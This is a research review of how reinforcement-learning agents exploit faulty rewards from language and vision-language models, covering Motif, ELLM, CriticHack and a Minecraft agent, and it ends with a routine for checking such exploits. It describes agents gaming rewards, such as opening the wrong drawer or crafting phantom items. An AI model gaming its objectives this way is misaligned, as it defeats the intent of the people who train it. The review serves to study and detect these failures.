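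Du and colleagues suggest four fixes: adding a novelty reward, telling the language model what the agent has already achieved, putting knowledge of the game in the prompt, and training the language model on the task. The last two would probably work best, but they change what a good result means. If the prompt includes the fact that players need a pickaxe, the agent's success in making one is no longer evidence that everyday knowledge was enough.

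### Which error does more damage

Several studies suggest that false rewards hurt learning more than missing ones. *Reinforcement Learning without Ground-Truth State* (2019) reports that performance fell sharply as the rate of false rewards increased, while agents tolerated missing rewards much better. *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar pattern with rewards from vision-language models, which process images and text together.

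The cleanest experiment used *Montezuma's Revenge*. The researchers calculated rewards for following instructions directly from the game's internal state, so they could add errors of a chosen kind. All the agents also had a novelty reward. They reached the goal in 100 per cent of cases both with no instruction reward and with a perfect one. When agents also earned a small reward for getting near each target, success fell to 73.3 per cent. When they could earn rewards for later instructions before completing earlier ones, it fell to 16.7 per cent. Those agents kept walking towards the exit without the key that opens it.

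Huang and colleagues also tested a variant of ELLM in which a vision-language model compared the agent's behaviour with a fixed list of instructions. Their remedy, BiMI, uses the reward

r = max(1[s ≥ q] − p, 0)

Here s is the similarity between the agent's behaviour and the instruction, and 1[s ≥ q] is 1 if s reaches a strict threshold q and 0 otherwise. The term p is the share of recent steps on which the model marked that instruction as fulfilled. If the model marks "climb the ladder" as fulfilled on 30 per cent of steps, it is probably wrong, so the reward falls from 1 to 0.7. The agent can earn the reward only once per instruction.

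| Reward, in addition to the game's own | *Montezuma's Revenge* | MiniGrid | Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (PPO) | 0.151 | 24.9 | 16.8 |
| Novelty | 0.174 | 55.5 | 19.7 |
| ELLM variant | 0.150 | 19.4 | 10.8 |
| ELLM variant with BiMI | 0.156 | 33.6 | 9.4 |
| ELLM variant and novelty | 0.178 | 30.9 | 11.8 |
| ELLM variant with BiMI, and novelty | 0.279 | 56.2 | 13.1 |

BiMI helped a lot in MiniGrid, a set of grid-world puzzles, but even there the best combination barely beat rewarding novelty alone. In Crafter, BiMI made the ELLM variant worse. Huang and colleagues point out that a Crafter player has to drink repeatedly, and BiMI reduces rewards for anything frequent.

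False rewards only partly explain the poor Crafter scores. The fixed instructions led towards a diamond and gave no guidance about zombie attacks, and Huang and colleagues say this inflexibility limited the agent's performance. The variant also had no language model choosing its goals, so the result provides little evidence about the quality of ELLM's advice.

On Crafter test data, about 98 per cent of the rewards that the vision-language model gave were correct, yet the agents did badly. This can happen when test data contains far more successes than real play does. Suppose a model wrongly gives a reward on 1 per cent of unsuccessful steps, and an episode has 1,000 steps with 2 real successes. The agent will get about 10 false rewards and at most 2 true ones. Training makes this worse, because it draws the agent towards whatever triggers the errors.

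### When success and exploitation rise together

A rising success rate does not rule out a serious exploit. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot to open the middle one of several drawers, using rewards from a vision-language model called Robometer. Success rose by 10.2 percentage points, from 17.2 per cent, but the share of attempts in which the robot failed the task and opened the wrong drawer rose by 10.9 points, from 14.1 per cent. When the reward came from the simulator's record of whether the right drawer was open, success rose by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.6, which is within the margin of error.

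Robometer had looked reliable beforehand because it scored a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure 85 per cent of the time. But most failures achieved very little, which made them easy to recognise. When successes were compared with wrong-drawer failures, Robometer scored the success higher only 54 per cent of the time.

Luo and colleagues explain the result with a standard formula for training that penalises large changes to the policy. In the ideal case, the new probability of an outcome x is

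p_new(x) = p_old(x) × exp(r(x) / β) / Z

where r(x) is its reward, β controls how strongly training holds the policy back, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. An outcome becomes more common if it scores better than the outcomes it can replace. It doesn't have to score better than success.

The starting shares in this example are close to those in the drawer task: 17 per cent successes, 14 per cent wrong drawers and 69 per cent other failures. With invented rewards of 0.6, 0.55 and 0.1, and β at 0.5, the shares become about 31, 23 and 46 per cent. Success and the wrong-drawer exploit both become more common, and other failures less common, even though the reward model scores success highest.

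The effect carried over to a physical robot. In 120 trials per condition, wrong-drawer failures rose from 8.3 to 24.2 per cent after Robometer training, compared with 10.0 per cent after training on the simulator's record. The formula needs only the untrained policy's attempts, so researchers can use it to check for likely failures before training. In a block-stacking task, Luo and colleagues predicted which of three arrangements would go wrong. In that arrangement, the share of wrong-object stacks rose from 20 to 69 per cent.

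To fix this, they redraw the images of each attempt with every object that the instruction doesn't mention put back where it started, then score them again. Opening the wrong drawer then looks the same as doing nothing. With this reward, success rose by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer failures rose by only 1.9. The method should suit games well, since researchers can redraw a game's images as easily as a simulator's, but it can't catch an exploit that involves an object the instruction mentions.

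Other recent studies find similar faults. In *RoboReward* (2026), Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model built for robotics, gave full marks for placing a toy monkey on a towel when the robot was still holding it in the air. *SOLE-R1* (2026) reports that when general-purpose models such as GPT-5 supplied the rewards, most failures showed high apparent success but low real success. *VLAW* (2026) reduced false positives by counting an attempt as successful only if the model gave "yes" a probability above 0.8, though the check used just 40 hand-labelled attempts. A stricter threshold usually misses more real successes, but the evidence on false rewards suggests this is often worthwhile.

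A better understanding of language also helps. *Online Intrinsic Rewards for Decision Making Agents from Large Language Model Feedback* (2024), a follow-up to Motif, compared two ways of rewarding NetHack agents. The first added up the embeddings of the words in a goal. It produced nearly identical agents for "collect gold but do not kill monsters" and "kill monsters but do not collect gold", because the goals contain the same words. The second asked a language model whether each event was helpful, and it produced agents that behaved differently, as intended.

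### A checking routine

Most of these exploits would be easy to find if researchers looked for them before reporting results:

1. **Watch successful episodes.** Choose them at random, since a highlight reel may leave out the strange ones. If an exploit accounts for a share e of successes, the chance of missing it in n episodes is (1 − e)ⁿ. With e at 10 per cent and 30 episodes, that is about 4 per cent. Motif's exploit was so common that a handful would have been enough.
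2. **Score success with a second test that the reward doesn't use.** For the oracle task, it could check which dungeon level the agent is on. Count near misses, such as the right action on the wrong object, separately from other failures.
3. **Compare captions with the game's state.** Use the agent's own play at several stages of training, because the agent may learn to seek out situations that the captioner gets wrong. Report errors for each goal as well as the average.
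4. **List what the language model never suggests.** Compare its suggestions with the skills that the game requires. A missing pickaxe won't show up in any measure of how good the suggestions are.
5. **Repeat the training with reworded prompts.** Write at least three versions in advance, train several agents with each, and report how the agents succeeded as well as how often.

If any of these checks reveals a loophole, researchers should close it and train new agents. Rescoring the old agents shows how much of their success did not depend on the loophole, and the new agents' performance shows whether the method can learn the intended task.

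The checks matter for baselines too. An agent without a language model may score lower only because it never found the exploit, and researchers would then mistakenly attribute the gap to the language model's common sense.

### Whether an exploit is foolish

No part of the system had the information needed to detect that the hallucinating agent was cheating, so its behavior isn't a clear failure of common sense. Most people know that imagining a person isn't the same as finding them, and few would eat a strange mold to complete an errand, but most would also know what the errand was. The policy never received an instruction to find the oracle, only a reward of 50 when something that looked like the oracle was nearby. Llama 2 judged one pair of messages at a time, with no information about the agent's goal.

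The agent was very good at earning the reward. It carried out a long plan and stopped fighting at the one point where fighting would have ruined the plan. Adjusting to the situation like this is part of common sense, even though the agent's goal was badly stated. The exploit is strong evidence that the success rate was misleading, but fairly weak evidence about how the agent would treat ordinary dangers.

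Other exploits leave the agent with less reward overall. Dharna and colleagues describe one by a Minecraft agent built on VPT, the network trained on videos of people playing. Clicking on a recipe and quickly closing the inventory makes an item appear there without the player having crafted it. The agent was rewarded for these phantom items but couldn't use them. It collected the reward for a crafting table without having a real one, so it missed the larger rewards for everything a table makes possible. A version trained only on the opening minutes of human games didn't do this, perhaps because nearly all of those players were making real tables.

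Dharna and colleagues conclude that the common sense in large pretrained models doesn't prevent exploits and can make them more sophisticated. Their cases support this, but a collection of surprising stories can't show how often it happens. In Motif, the exploit was possible because Llama 2's knowledge reached the agent only as rewards for messages, and those rewards didn't include everyday knowledge about what counts as finding someone.

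Researchers can test whether an agent is competently pursuing a bad goal or just repeating a habit. They could close the loophole in the oracle task, let the agent keep learning, and count how many more molds it eats before it tries something else. They would need to compare this count with that of an agent that learned the same trick without a language model, for instance by starting its training next to a mold. If the guided agent gave up sooner, its training had probably taught it something more flexible than the trick.
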